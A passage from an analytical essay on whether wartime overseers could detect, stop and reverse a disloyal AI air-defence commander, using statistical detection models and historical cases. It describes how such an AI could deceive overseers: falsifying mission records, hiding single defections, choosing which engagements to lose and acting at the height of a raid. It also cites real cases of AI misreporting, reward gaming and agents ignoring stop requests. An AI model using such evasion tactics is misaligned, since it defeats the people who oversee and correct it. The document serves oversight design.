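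Their opponents can say that the check worked. It came in wartime, with aircraft airborne, and before anyone boarded the ship. If officials looked again because of the prospect of a fight with China, high stakes made them more willing to check, as money did in the laboratory. But the accounts don't give their reason for looking. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed what checks the report passed through before it reached the operation's planners.

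Boarding a ship also takes hours to arrange and can stop at any point before contact, but an interceptor launch doesn't allow that time. The public would be less likely to hear about errors that the first reviewer caught or that nobody caught, so we can't tell from this one near miss how often such checks succeed.

Some officials told CNN that AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. If the officials are right, some of the time pressure comes from the AI itself. Once a tool can draft a report in a minute, a supervisor may expect ten reports in the time one used to take, whether or not there is a crisis.

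### Lavender and the *Vincennes*

The reported 20-second approvals mentioned earlier were for targets from Israel's Lavender system. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and say Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. They mention the controversy only in a footnote and don't try to settle it.

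Even if the 20-second figure is right, it doesn't show that time pressure caused the short reviews. An officer might spend 20 seconds because the target will move, because he trusts the machine, because the screen shows nothing else to examine, or because his superiors decided that was enough. Kahn and colleagues argue that when an organisation tells staff, through its standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with the organisation rather than with an operator's automation bias. Such a policy could apply in quiet months as well as in a crisis.

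Pressure can also make people trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment. More trust in the machine would have saved the passengers. The usual example of too much trust is the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

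The *Vincennes* crew believed they were under attack. Stress may push people to accept machine output that fits what they already expect and reject output that doesn't. A disloyal AI commander would benefit from this if its lies matched its crew's fears. The crew might readily believe a false report of a second raid, yet dismiss a correct message from an allied radar that the sky was clear.

### Separating time, willingness and information

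Of the three ways a crisis might make people check machine advice less, lack of information has the best evidence. People relied more on the face-recognition system when they had seen the faces only briefly, and at Minab the data that planners used lacked the relevant facts. The effect of having less time is fairly well supported when people see the machine's answer first, but weak or reversed when they give their own answer first. The most doubtful explanation is that a crisis makes people less willing to check. People given an optional timer hurried more than it called for, but financial stakes made people slower and more sceptical.

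An experiment could separate the three by putting air-defence officers in a simulator with an AI that occasionally proposes a bad plan. The researchers would vary the deadline (30 seconds in some sessions, five minutes in others), whether officers have a second radar picture, and whether a plan goes ahead or stops when time runs out. They would measure willingness by recording how often officers open the evidence behind a plan and how much time they leave unused. Mysyshyn, the researcher who testified to Congress in September, has similarly asked for tests of whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure, according to Military Times.

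The same officers would need to take part in both calm and crisis sessions. The order should vary between officers, because people who have worked against a clock may keep hurrying afterwards. A hostile planner should choose some of the bad plans for their plausibility, since random errors are probably easier to spot.

Such a study would have to be large. Researchers would need roughly 390 bad plans under each of the two deadlines to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share that officers catch. Perhaps only one plan in 100 can be bad if the AI is to seem trustworthy, so the study would need 78,000 plans in all. At 400 plans a shift, that is 195 shifts, and somewhat more because each officer would judge many plans. An armed force that already trains its crews in simulators could collect this data over a year or two of ordinary exercises.

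## Whether a defection could be told apart from error, bad luck and enemy action

An officer with the time, the will and the information to check an AI commander may find something wrong and still not know the cause. Suppose an air-defence AI moves a battery away from a port, and a missile hits the port that night. The AI may have misjudged the raid or had bad luck. The enemy may have fooled it with a false radar track. Or the AI may have moved the battery so that the port would be destroyed. These explanations require conflicting responses. A mistake calls for a software fix, and bad luck for no change. If the enemy planted the track, the crews should distrust their radar and keep the AI, whereas after a defection they should trust the radar and remove every copy of the AI.

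George Marshall avoided this problem by removing generals who failed, without first determining why they had failed. That works when failures are rare. Under nightly raids, every commander loses something each week, and a cabinet that replaced its AI after each loss would soon run out of replacements.

### Why war hides a deviation

An air-defence system that fails to stop three raids in ten may be doing well, whereas a civilian air traffic system that lost one aircraft in ten would obviously have something wrong with it. Plans also change for good reasons. If the cabinet decides on Wednesday that the railways matter more than the port, anyone who has seen only Monday's plan will think the AI is disobeying orders when it follows the new decision.

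A loyal AI may behave strangely because the enemy has deceived it. An enemy that wanted the AI switched off could also forge evidence of disloyalty. It might even tamper with the model itself, and CNAS notes that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one.

Skill also makes defection hard to detect, because a commander that is better than its overseers will make some moves they would never have chosen. Suppose a loyal AI makes 400 proposals per shift, and eight of them (2%) look wrong to the duty officer but turn out well. A disloyal AI adds a ninth as an act of defection. If the officer blocks all nine, she loses eight of the moves that made the AI worth having, but if she approves odd moves because they usually work, she approves the defection as well.

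Misalignment differs from ordinary unreliability in ways that officers could look for. According to CNAS, an unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, while a misaligned one may keep working towards the wrong objective and resist correction. Greater capability tends to improve an unreliable system's results but can make a misaligned system's results worse. An officer could test for resistance by ordering the battery back to the port and watching whether the AI finds a new reason to move it the next night. This might expose an AI with a crude wrong aim, but a patient misaligned AI would leave the battery at the port, and a loyal one might have a good reason to move it again.

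### How many engagements it takes

Suppose a loyal AI would lose 30% of its engagements, and a subtly disloyal one loses 40% because it throws some it could have won. An engagement here is one night's raid on one defended site. The overseers count losses and investigate if there are too many. They accept a 5% chance of accusing a loyal AI, and they want an 80% chance of catching a disloyal one. The usual normal approximation gives the number of engagements they need:

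n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is the loyal loss rate and *p*₁ the disloyal one. The value of *z*₁ is 1.645, which corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test, and *z*₂ is 0.842, which corresponds to an 80% chance of detection. With these figures,

n = [(1.645 × 0.458 + 0.842 × 0.490) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 136.

Over 136 engagements, a loyal AI would lose about 41 and a disloyal one about 54. The overseers would investigate if the AI lost 50. At one raid a night, 136 engagements would take four and a half months.

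A heavier bombardment provides data faster, but less data than the number of missiles suggests. If the enemy fires 100 missiles a night and the overseers count each one as an engagement, they reach the required 136 on the second night. However, missiles fired on the same night meet the same weather, jamming and tactics, so their results are not independent. A correlation of only 0.05 between them multiplies the required number by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six. The overseers would then need roughly 810 missiles, which would take about eight nights.

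An alarm would still leave plenty of doubt. If the overseers began 5% confident that the AI was disloyal, an alarm would raise their confidence to about 46%. It would also show only that the AI was losing more than expected, which a clever enemy or a software fault could explain as well as disloyalty could.

The calculation assumes that everyone knows a loyal AI would lose 30%, but nobody knows that figure in a new war against an enemy who keeps changing tactics.

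| What the overseers know about the loyal loss rate | Actual loss rate of the disloyal AI | Engagements needed |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 30% | 40% | 136 |
| It is exactly 30% | 35% | 534 |
| It could be as high as 35% | 40% | 573 |
| It could be as high as 40% | 40% | No number is enough |

In the third row, the overseers have to set their alarm by the 35% figure, or they would accuse too many loyal systems. Five points of uncertainty has the same effect as halving the AI's disloyalty. The overseers could measure the loyal rate, rather than guess it, by having a second system they trust defend similar sites against the same enemy. That takes about 280 engagements for each system, and the two would have to be equally skilled, because a difference in skill would look like disloyalty.

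A defecting AI could also keep its loss rate at 30% and choose which engagements to lose. It might lose power stations where a loyal AI would lose warehouses. To catch this, overseers would have to look for patterns in what it lost, and there are many possible patterns. If they tested 20 unrelated ones at the 5% level, a loyal AI would trigger at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

### A single act leaves no pattern

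Counting losses would not expose an AI that serves loyally for 200 nights and betrays its government once. Suppose that on one night it deliberately leaves a power station exposed and the station is lost. A loyal AI loses 30% of its engagements anyway, so the loss is only 3.3 times as likely if the AI is disloyal. That raises the overseers' suspicion from 5% to 15%. In the earlier example with wartime stakes, switching the AI off made sense only above 25%, so on their evidence the overseers would be right to leave the disloyal AI in command.

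Stronger evidence would have to come from how the AI reached its decision, or from someone who saw something that its explanation didn't fit.

### Who sees both the order and the result

Secrecy makes that second kind of evidence scarce. Suppose the AI falsely tells the duty officer that it moved a battery north to meet a raid, and no raid comes. The officer knows only what the AI told her, and the crew knows that no raid came but not why it was moved. The officer and crew might compare notes after an exercise, but in a war need-to-know rules may prevent them from doing so. An auditor or journalist outside the command would see neither the order nor what happened at the new position.

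Some armed forces have offices that compare what commanders intended with what happened. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme does this, though for a narrower purpose than overseeing an AI commander would require. Its 2022 action plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be finished by the end of September 2025. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had fully implemented none of the objectives.

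By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven. Then two senior officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but his subordinates acted as if he had. The programme then lost the staff and database funding mentioned earlier. The database of civilian-harm incidents had been due to open in October 2025. The Army also stopped funding instructors who trained red teams to challenge target identifications.

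The programme had also struggled to measure its progress. Each part of the department reported its own, and one official told the inspectors that the resulting data was incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had verified the reports from combatant commands. The DoD Inspector General recommended that the policy office write a plan for complying with the law, but the office declined, so the Inspector General lists the recommendation as unresolved.

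The findings may be too lenient. A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the report a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026), and Just Security describes concerns about whether the inspector general's office is still politically independent. The Intercept also reports that, on the day the findings came out, the commander overseeing the war in Iran said US forces had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The unfunded database could have helped them do so. By July, the centre's remaining staff lacked visibility into operations, a source told The Intercept.

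This is good evidence that outside review can be very weak in wartime, but war did not cause most of the damage. The cuts began a year before the fighting in Iran. They fit the view that governments weaken oversight in peacetime and discover the consequences later.

### Reconstructing an AI's decision afterwards

Even a well-staffed office might not be able to work out why an AI did something. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the congressional hearing in September 2026 that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation, according to Military Times. He added that small changes in a statistical system's inputs can produce very different outputs.

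An article in War on the Rocks discusses the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021. The reviewers could establish what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed, and armed forces improve their procedures by learning such things. They can't learn this way if nobody can trace how an AI picked a target. The article recommends redesigning oversight around systems that people can audit, rather than giving up AI targeting.

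At the hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International said the US military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributed to a wrongful strike, so outsiders cannot determine what happened at Minab. She wants the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to state whether AI was involved. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked to what extent, if at all, the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without such checks, overseers would lack the loss rate that the statistical test starts from.

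### General Lavelle's false reports

In 1972 the US Air Force discovered that crews under General John Lavelle, who ran its air war in Vietnam from Saigon, were falsifying reports of their strikes. Washington had halted the regular bombing of North Vietnam, and fighters escorting reconnaissance flights could attack air defences only if those defences fired or their radar locked on. The Air Force called such attacks "protective reaction".

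On 23 January 1972 Lavelle was in his command post when a pilot radioed that a strike on an airfield had met no enemy reaction. Only a reaction could justify the strike, so Lavelle told his staff that they could not report "no reaction", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lavelle* (2006). His operations chief passed the message on. Two days later, at a base in Thailand, Sergeant Lonnie Franks debriefed two airmen who said that nobody had fired at them but that they had instructions to report otherwise. Franks's supervisor told him to invent the details, and he recorded 10 to 15 rounds of anti-aircraft fire.

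He couldn't complain to the wing's inspector general, because that officer was also the deputy wing commander and already knew. Instead he wrote to a senator from his home state, Harold Hughes. The letter reached the Air Force chief of staff on 8 March, and an investigator left for Saigon the next day. Two weeks later the investigator reported that some missions had broken the rules. The Air Force eventually counted 28 such missions, involving about 147 flights. It removed Lavelle and announced that he had retired for health reasons.

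The case counts partly against the wartime claim. A sergeant exposed Lavelle, a four-star general, in the middle of a war, about four months after the first disputed strikes and six weeks after falsifying his own first report. Once the investigator arrived, everyone talked to him freely, including Lavelle.

On the other hand, many people knew and said nothing. The wing commander, Colonel Charles Gabriel, assumed that Lavelle had the authority to give such orders. His wing also sent Lavelle's headquarters separate, accurate reports of what it had hit. Gabriel guessed that the false version, which went to many more readers, was meant to keep a secret from some of them. The guess was reasonable because the government had for years used cover stories to hide its strikes in Laos. Secrecy reduced the number of people who could notice the falsehood and gave those who did notice an innocent explanation.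 In an army that uses cover stories, an AI commander's false reports could go unnoticed or be excused in the same way.

Evidence that emerged decades later makes Lavelle look less like a rebel. *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2007) drew on newly released recordings of the president. In one, from 3 February 1972, Nixon widened protective reaction to include preventive attacks on missile sites, but wanted the military to keep calling the attacks protective (State Department Office of the Historian, *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*). "Who the hell's going to say that they didn't fire?" he asked. That June he told reporters that Lavelle's bombing had not been authorised.

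The recording doesn't clear Lavelle completely. Nixon's instruction covered only missile sites and was to lapse on 17 February, when he left for China. The disputed strikes had begun in November, and no public record shows whether anyone passed the instruction on. *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026) makes a stronger argument for him. From early February, accurate summaries of about 70% of the disputed strikes went up the chain of command to Nixon, and nobody objected. Lavelle also said he had meant the crews to report enemy radar, which he believed was always tracking them, but the form listed only missiles, guns, small arms and fighters. The Pentagon's top lawyer later said there was only one mission on which he could prove that the enemy had not fired.

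Clodfelter argues for restoring Lavelle's rank, but other reviewers disagree with him. A panel under the former FBI director William Webster concluded in 2015 that it could not call Lavelle's service in Vietnam honourable. WGBH (2012) reports that it was still unclear how Lavelle's message became garbled on its way down to Franks. So after two congressional inquiries, sworn testimony and the release of the president's private conversations, people still disagree about whether Lavelle defied his superiors, misunderstood them or did what they wanted.

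Much of the confusion came from Lavelle's superiors. Lavelle said the defence secretary had privately told him to interpret the rules liberally and promised to back him. A House subcommittee raised the possibility that his superiors had tacitly approved his actions, according to the news report *Pentagon's secrecy criticised*. Overseers can judge whether a commander has exceeded its orders only if they know what the orders were. If a minister hints to an AI that she would tolerate a few strikes across the border, it becomes much harder to tell later whether the AI defected.

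The timing also helped Franks, because the affair took place in a lull before the war's crisis. North Vietnam invaded the South on 30 March, three weeks after his letter reached the chief of staff, and American aircraft were soon attacking the same kinds of targets every day with full permission. If he had written a month later, nobody would still have had a reason to question the strikes described in the false reports.

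### The sergeant's place in an AI-run staff

Franks had heard the crew's account and had to write the official one, so he knew that they differed. Falsifying the record also required his help, because somebody had to make up the gunfire. An AI running a staff could collect the crews' accounts and write the mission records itself, so it could falsify a record without asking anyone to lie.

It is hard to see who would take his place. A battery crew would know that no missile came, but might never see the AI's record of the night. The duty officer would see the record but not what happened in the sky. An engineer who maintained the system's data might have access to both kinds of information, but she would need to know enough about air defence to recognise the problem, and she might work for the company that sold the AI. Another AI could compare every record with every crew's account, but somebody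 would have to give it a way to report what it found. Its developers might train it not to go outside the chain of command, since CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing as one way misalignment could appear.

A government could create the post deliberately. Each week, an officer outside the command would pick mission records at random and ask the crews what they had seen. If the AI falsified 5% of its records, checking 60 records would give her a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. Such checks would be far more efficient than counting losses, because a loyal AI often loses battles but has no reason to invent a raid. She would still have to allow for tired crews who misremember. And if the AI told only one lie in 1,000 records, her 60 checks would have a 6% chance of finding it.

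She would also need protection and somewhere to take her findings. After a newspaper revealed that the whistleblower was a sergeant from Iowa, colleagues could easily identify Franks. His job became difficult, he asked for a transfer, and the Air Force made him a clerk typist. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the September hearing that information about military AI still often comes from whistleblowers and investigative reporters.

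### Logs and replays

Machines can make some of this easier. Lavelle and his operations chief gave different accounts of what a remark in the command post had meant, whereas an AI commander's exact orders could be on file, together with the data it had when it issued them. Many current models also write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. CNAS cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5, released in 2025, sometimes claimed to have done things it had not, a lie that a reader could have caught because the model's written reasoning contradicted it. CNAS warns, however, that training models not to write down bad intentions may teach them to hide those intentions.

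Investigators could also replay an AI's decision, which they can't do with a general's. Suppose the AI's stated reason for holding back 60 interceptors was that it expected a larger raid. They could run it again on the same night's data with the signs of that raid removed. If it still holds back 60, the stated reason was probably false. Small changes in the input can alter the output a good deal, as Chapa said, so they would need perhaps 100 replays. They would also need the exact version of the model that made the decision, which the military would have to take care to preserve if it installs a new one every month. The AI must also be unable to tell a replay from a real raid.

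In wartime, logs are useful only if the AI can't edit them, if they survive an attack on the command post, and if people with the right clearances have time to read them. If an AI makes 400 proposals in a shift, reading the reasoning behind them at ten minutes each would take 67 hours. A replay also takes time, so it is more likely to explain a defection afterwards than to catch one in progress.

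### Separate sensors, rival models and allies

An AI that controls what its overseers see can make failure look like success. In an experiment that CNAS describes, human judges watched through a camera and rewarded a robotic arm for grasping an object. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. A second camera to one side would have shown that the arm wasn't holding the object.

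For an air-defence AI, the second camera might be an old radar with its own operators, or fire brigades who report what burned. Overseers can use these sources to prove that a raid never happened. The sources also help with the uncertain baseline, because overseers who know how large each raid was and how effective the jamming was can compare similar nights. That could reduce the number of engagements needed from 573 towards 136. In war, this works only if the sensors survive and their reports reach the overseers without passing through the AI. Even then, the reports can't show why the AI let something happen.

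A second model might help explain the reasons. The War on the Rocks article suggests using AI as a permanent red team that tests each targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. CNAS says the checker must be independent of the first model and about as capable, which is hard to arrange if one company is well ahead of the rest. The checker would need its own computers at the command post and its own copy of the raw data, since a summary written by the first AI could mislead it too.

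Two good strategists also disagree often. If the models differed on 20% of 400 proposals, the duty officer would have 80 disputes to settle each shift, which would take more than 13 hours at ten minutes each. She could settle only the largest ones, and a disloyal AI might keep its moves small until it struck. An armed force can test such checks before a war. CNAS recommends exercises in which a red team gets the access that a misaligned model would have and tries to do harm without being caught. If the force ran the same exercise under normal conditions and again with wartime secrecy and deadlines, the difference between the two detection rates would show how much wartime conditions reduce detection.

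Allies have the advantage that the AI's own government can't easily order them to keep quiet. A neighbouring country's radar might show 40 missiles on a night when the AI reported 90. But allied officers would have to know what the AI had reported, and governments often withhold such information even from allies. They would also have to be willing to tell a partner under attack that its defence system was lying, when their own equipment might be wrong. A prewar agreement to exchange raw radar counts every day would spare them that choice, because both governments would receive both sets of figures whether or not anyone suspected anything.

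## Whether a defecting AI commander could be stopped or its acts undone

If an ally's radar counts convince a cabinet that its air-defence AI is lying, the cabinet still has to get an order to the batteries, defend the country without the AI and repair whatever the AI has done. The cabinet could fail at any of these even with perfect evidence that the AI has defected.

### When an order to stop can't get through

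Stopping an AI commander should not depend on its cooperation. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, mentions a safety researcher at Meta whose AI agent began deleting her inbox and ignored her requests to stop. A cabinet that can only ask its AI commander to stand down could also be ignored. The cabinet needs a line to the battery crews that does not run through the AI, and the crews need a way to disconnect the AI from their launchers.

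An enemy may cut that line, so the cabinet has to decide in advance what happens when contact fails. Drone designers face a similar choice, since a drone that loses its link can circle and wait, fly home or carry on with its mission. The equivalent options for an air-defence AI are that nobody fires until the link returns, that control goes back to the local crews, or that the AI goes on commanding unsupervised, which is the broadest form of pre-delegation.

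Suppose that one night the enemy fires 100 missiles and jams every link to headquarters. As in the earlier example, the AI would let 10 through and human staff would let 30 through, and losing the war counts as 10,000.

| Default when contact fails | Cost if the AI is loyal | Cost if it defects that night |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 100 | 100 |
| Return control to crews | 30 | 30 |
| Let the AI continue | 10 | 10,000 |

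Holding fire gives a disloyal AI nothing to command and doesn't rely on the crews' skill, but it is the worst choice against the enemy. Letting the AI continue is better than returning control to the crews only if the chance of a defection that night is below about 0.2%. If no trained crews are left, the alternative is to hold fire, and the cabinet should then let the AI continue at any chance below about 0.9%, more than four times the risk it should accept when crews are available.

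The enemy will adapt to whichever default the cabinet picks for lost contact. If the batteries stop firing, the enemy will jam communications before every raid. If the AI continues, jamming helps the enemy less, but it leaves a disloyal AI unsupervised for a night. An AI that runs the communications network could also cause an outage itself, or claim that an order to stop never arrived. The crews should therefore judge for themselves whether the link has failed.

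In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, Johnson (2023) uses two terms from nuclear strategy that fit this problem. Positive control means the features and procedures that let forces act when the proper authority orders it, and negative control means those that prevent them from acting otherwise. In an interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre calls the tension between them the "always/never dilemma".

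A compromise is to make the AI's authority expire. The cabinet might send the crews a code every few hours, and if no code came, the crews would disconnect the AI and take over. If outages last two hours on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, only 5% last longer than six hours, so a six-hour limit would rarely remove a loyal AI. But it would also give a disloyal AI up to six hours to act. A one-hour limit would leave a disloyal AI much less time, but it would expire in 61% of outages.

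Governments may also have a reason to make pre-delegation hard to cancel. Johnson discusses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "little black box" that retaliates automatically after an attack. The box deters better if nobody can call off the retaliation, because the enemy then gains nothing by testing whether leaders would go through with it. The Soviet Union built a similar automated system for nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter. A government might likewise give up its own means of stopping the AI to convince its enemy that jamming is useless.

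Johnson thinks such a device would increase the danger of accidental war, and he reports that nuclear-armed states currently agree that automating retaliation isn't worth the risk. He acknowledges that his arguments are mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about how nuclear crises escalate.

### The submarine B-59

The best-known case of a cut-off commander with a nuclear weapon involved a human, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59. It was one of four diesel submarines that left for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, American ships and aircraft were hunting B-59 and dropping practice depth charges to signal it to surface. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the US Navy didn't know about the torpedo.

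Vadim Orlov, who headed the submarine's radio intercept unit, gave the most famous account. He said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo while B-59 was still underwater. In the translation published by the National Security Archive, Savitsky then consulted a political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, controlled his anger and surfaced.

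Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, described a different sequence in a 2012 interview with the National Security Archive (2022). In his version, B-59 had already surfaced when searchlights and gunfire convinced Savitsky that war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

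Ketov was not on board, and Arkhipov, who was, never confirmed that there was an order. According to the National Security Archive, Arkhipov said in a 1997 talk that Savitsky was so shocked by the lights that he "physically could not give any orders". Arkhipov raised the nuclear danger only indirectly, saying that a captain in that state might instinctively have dived and believed he was at war.

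Two other B-59 officers, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also left accounts, which historians interpret differently. The National Security Archive cites them alongside Ketov as evidence of the order to dive and use the torpedo. Peace News notes that both officers, like Orlov, place the order before the submarine surfaced. It is also unclear how close Savitsky came to firing, because the warhead needed some preparation, according to The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

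In every version, something aboard the submarine restrained Savitsky, and Moscow played no part. Some of the protection was accidental. A launch normally required only two officers' approval, and Arkhipov, whose rank gave him a say, was aboard only by coincidence. If Ketov is right, a blocked stairway also gave Arkhipov time to speak.

An AI commander connected directly to its launchers would have no stairway to delay it, but searchlights wouldn't have blinded it, and it might have recognised the signals sooner. Savitsky was mistaken rather than disloyal, so a colleague could change his mind by showing him the facts. That wouldn't work on a disloyal AI, which would already know them. Overseers who wanted Arkhipov's kind of protection would have to station a person with each unit that is out of contact and make the gravest acts depend on something only that person could do, such as turning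 a key. That would be practical for a nuclear torpedo, but much less so for an interceptor that must launch within a minute.

### The price of removing the AI

Overseers who can reach the batteries still have to decide whether to remove the AI. Let *q* be the probability that it has defected, *D* the loss if a defecting AI stays in command, *r* the added chance of defeat if they remove it, and *W* the cost of defeat. Removal pays when

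*q* × *D* > *r* × *W*.

In the earlier calculation about switching off an AI, the harm of removing a loyal one was a single number. Here that harm depends on how badly the country needs the AI to avoid defeat. The country suffers this harm whether or not the AI is loyal, because it has to fight without the AI.

| Added chance of defeat (*r*) | Suspicion needed if *D* equals *W* | Suspicion needed if *D* is half of *W* |
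|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.30 | 30% | 60% |

In the last section's example, losing a power station raised the overseers' suspicion of their AI to 15%. That would justify removing the AI if *r* were 0.05, but not if *r* were 0.30. An AI that had made itself indispensable would be safer from removal than one that had only hidden its aims well.

Scharre compares this with stock exchanges, which have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too sharply. A trading halt applies to everyone on the exchange, but war has no equivalent mechanism, so a country that pauses its AI stops only its own side.

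Overseers may do better to wait for a lull before removing the AI. Suppose *D* equals *W*, *q* is 15%, and *r* is 0.30 during a raid but 0.05 at dawn. If a fifth of the harm from a defection would come before dawn, removing the AI at dawn produces an expected gain of 7% of *W*, while removing it immediately produces an expected loss of 15% of *W*. If four-fifths of the harm would come before dawn, removal at dawn also produces a small expected loss, so leaving the AI in command is the best choice on these figures. A disloyal AI would therefore gain from acting quickly at the height of a raid.

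### The Patriot in 2003

During the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, commanders removed a highly automated weapon in the middle of the war. The weapon was the Patriot, an air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder did not respond, probably because its power supply had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado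 GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The same inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and couldn't see the wider air picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft. The Army had also taught its crews to react quickly and trust the system. Time pressure, poor communications and trust in the machine all contributed to the error. The rules of engagement allowed the launch, so commanders had no disobedience to punish.

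Commanders then tried a partial restraint, keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby so that it could not fire until someone had checked the target again. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this failed in April. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

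The account by Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the Patriot for the Army, differs slightly from US Central Command's. Central Command's investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 news report by Thomas Ricks in the AI Incident Database. In both accounts, the partial restraint didn't prevent the launch.

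The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask permission. Scharre also describes the system as effectively offline for the rest of the invasion. The National Interest's *Fact* gives a milder account, in which commanders barred crews from using fully automatic mode and told pilots to use a more reliable identification signal. Either way, the batteries stayed in place and commanders restricted only their authority to fire.

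The coalition gave up little because the threat was small. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The Iraqi Air Force had "essentially ceased to exist" before the invasion, according to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *Operation Iraqi Freedom*. A few missiles could have killed many soldiers but were very unlikely to make the coalition lose the war, so *r* in the formula was close to zero. *D* was modest too, because the next mistake would probably have destroyed one aircraft. But Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that two of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, so another mistake was plausible.

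Other defences are a weaker explanation for why restricting the Patriot did little harm. Coalition fighters could have dealt with Iraqi aircraft, but the Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and fighters could not easily replace it there. All nine successful or probably successful intercepts came before the restriction, and Hawley writes that "luckily" there were no more missiles to shoot down. Commanders could not have been sure of that when they ordered the restriction.

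American commanders would have found the same decision much harder in 2026. According to TWZ, the Army command responsible for air defence in the Middle East said it had neutralised more than 1,200 missiles and drones during the war with Iran. The Patriot was not responsible for all of these, but withdrawing the batteries' authority for several weeks would still have exposed American bases to far more than a handful of missiles.

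The Patriot was also easier to remove than a disloyal AI commander would be. Its failures were visible, it had no aims of its own and it could not argue for keeping its authority. The Patriot units were under the operational control of the Air Force, which didn't own them and whose pilots were at risk. A service that had built its whole defence around an AI commander might be slower to remove it.

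### Removing Claude during the Iran war

The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude gives some idea of how long it takes to remove a tool that only supports decisions. Quartz reported that Central Command was still using Claude when the war began. Replacing it could take three months or more, according to TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*.

Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Air Force Times reported that some users were delaying the switch and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute ended.

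This probably overstates how long an emergency removal would take. The government did not suspect Claude of defecting, so *q* was near zero and there was little reason to accept a gap during a war. But an order to remove an AI commander would depend on the same sort of people, who would have to give up a system they trusted.

### Acts that nobody can undo

Overseers can reverse a defection only if they notice and stop it before the damage becomes permanent. How long they have depends on what the AI has done.

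| Act | When the damage becomes permanent | What overseers could still recover |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a battery away from a port | When a missile hits the port | The battery, and the port if they act first |
| Wasting interceptors on decoys | As each one launches | Interceptors not yet fired |
| Launching a nuclear weapon | At the latest, on detonation | Control of the remaining weapons |
| Widening its own permissions | At no fixed moment | All of its authority, if people still obey the cabinet |

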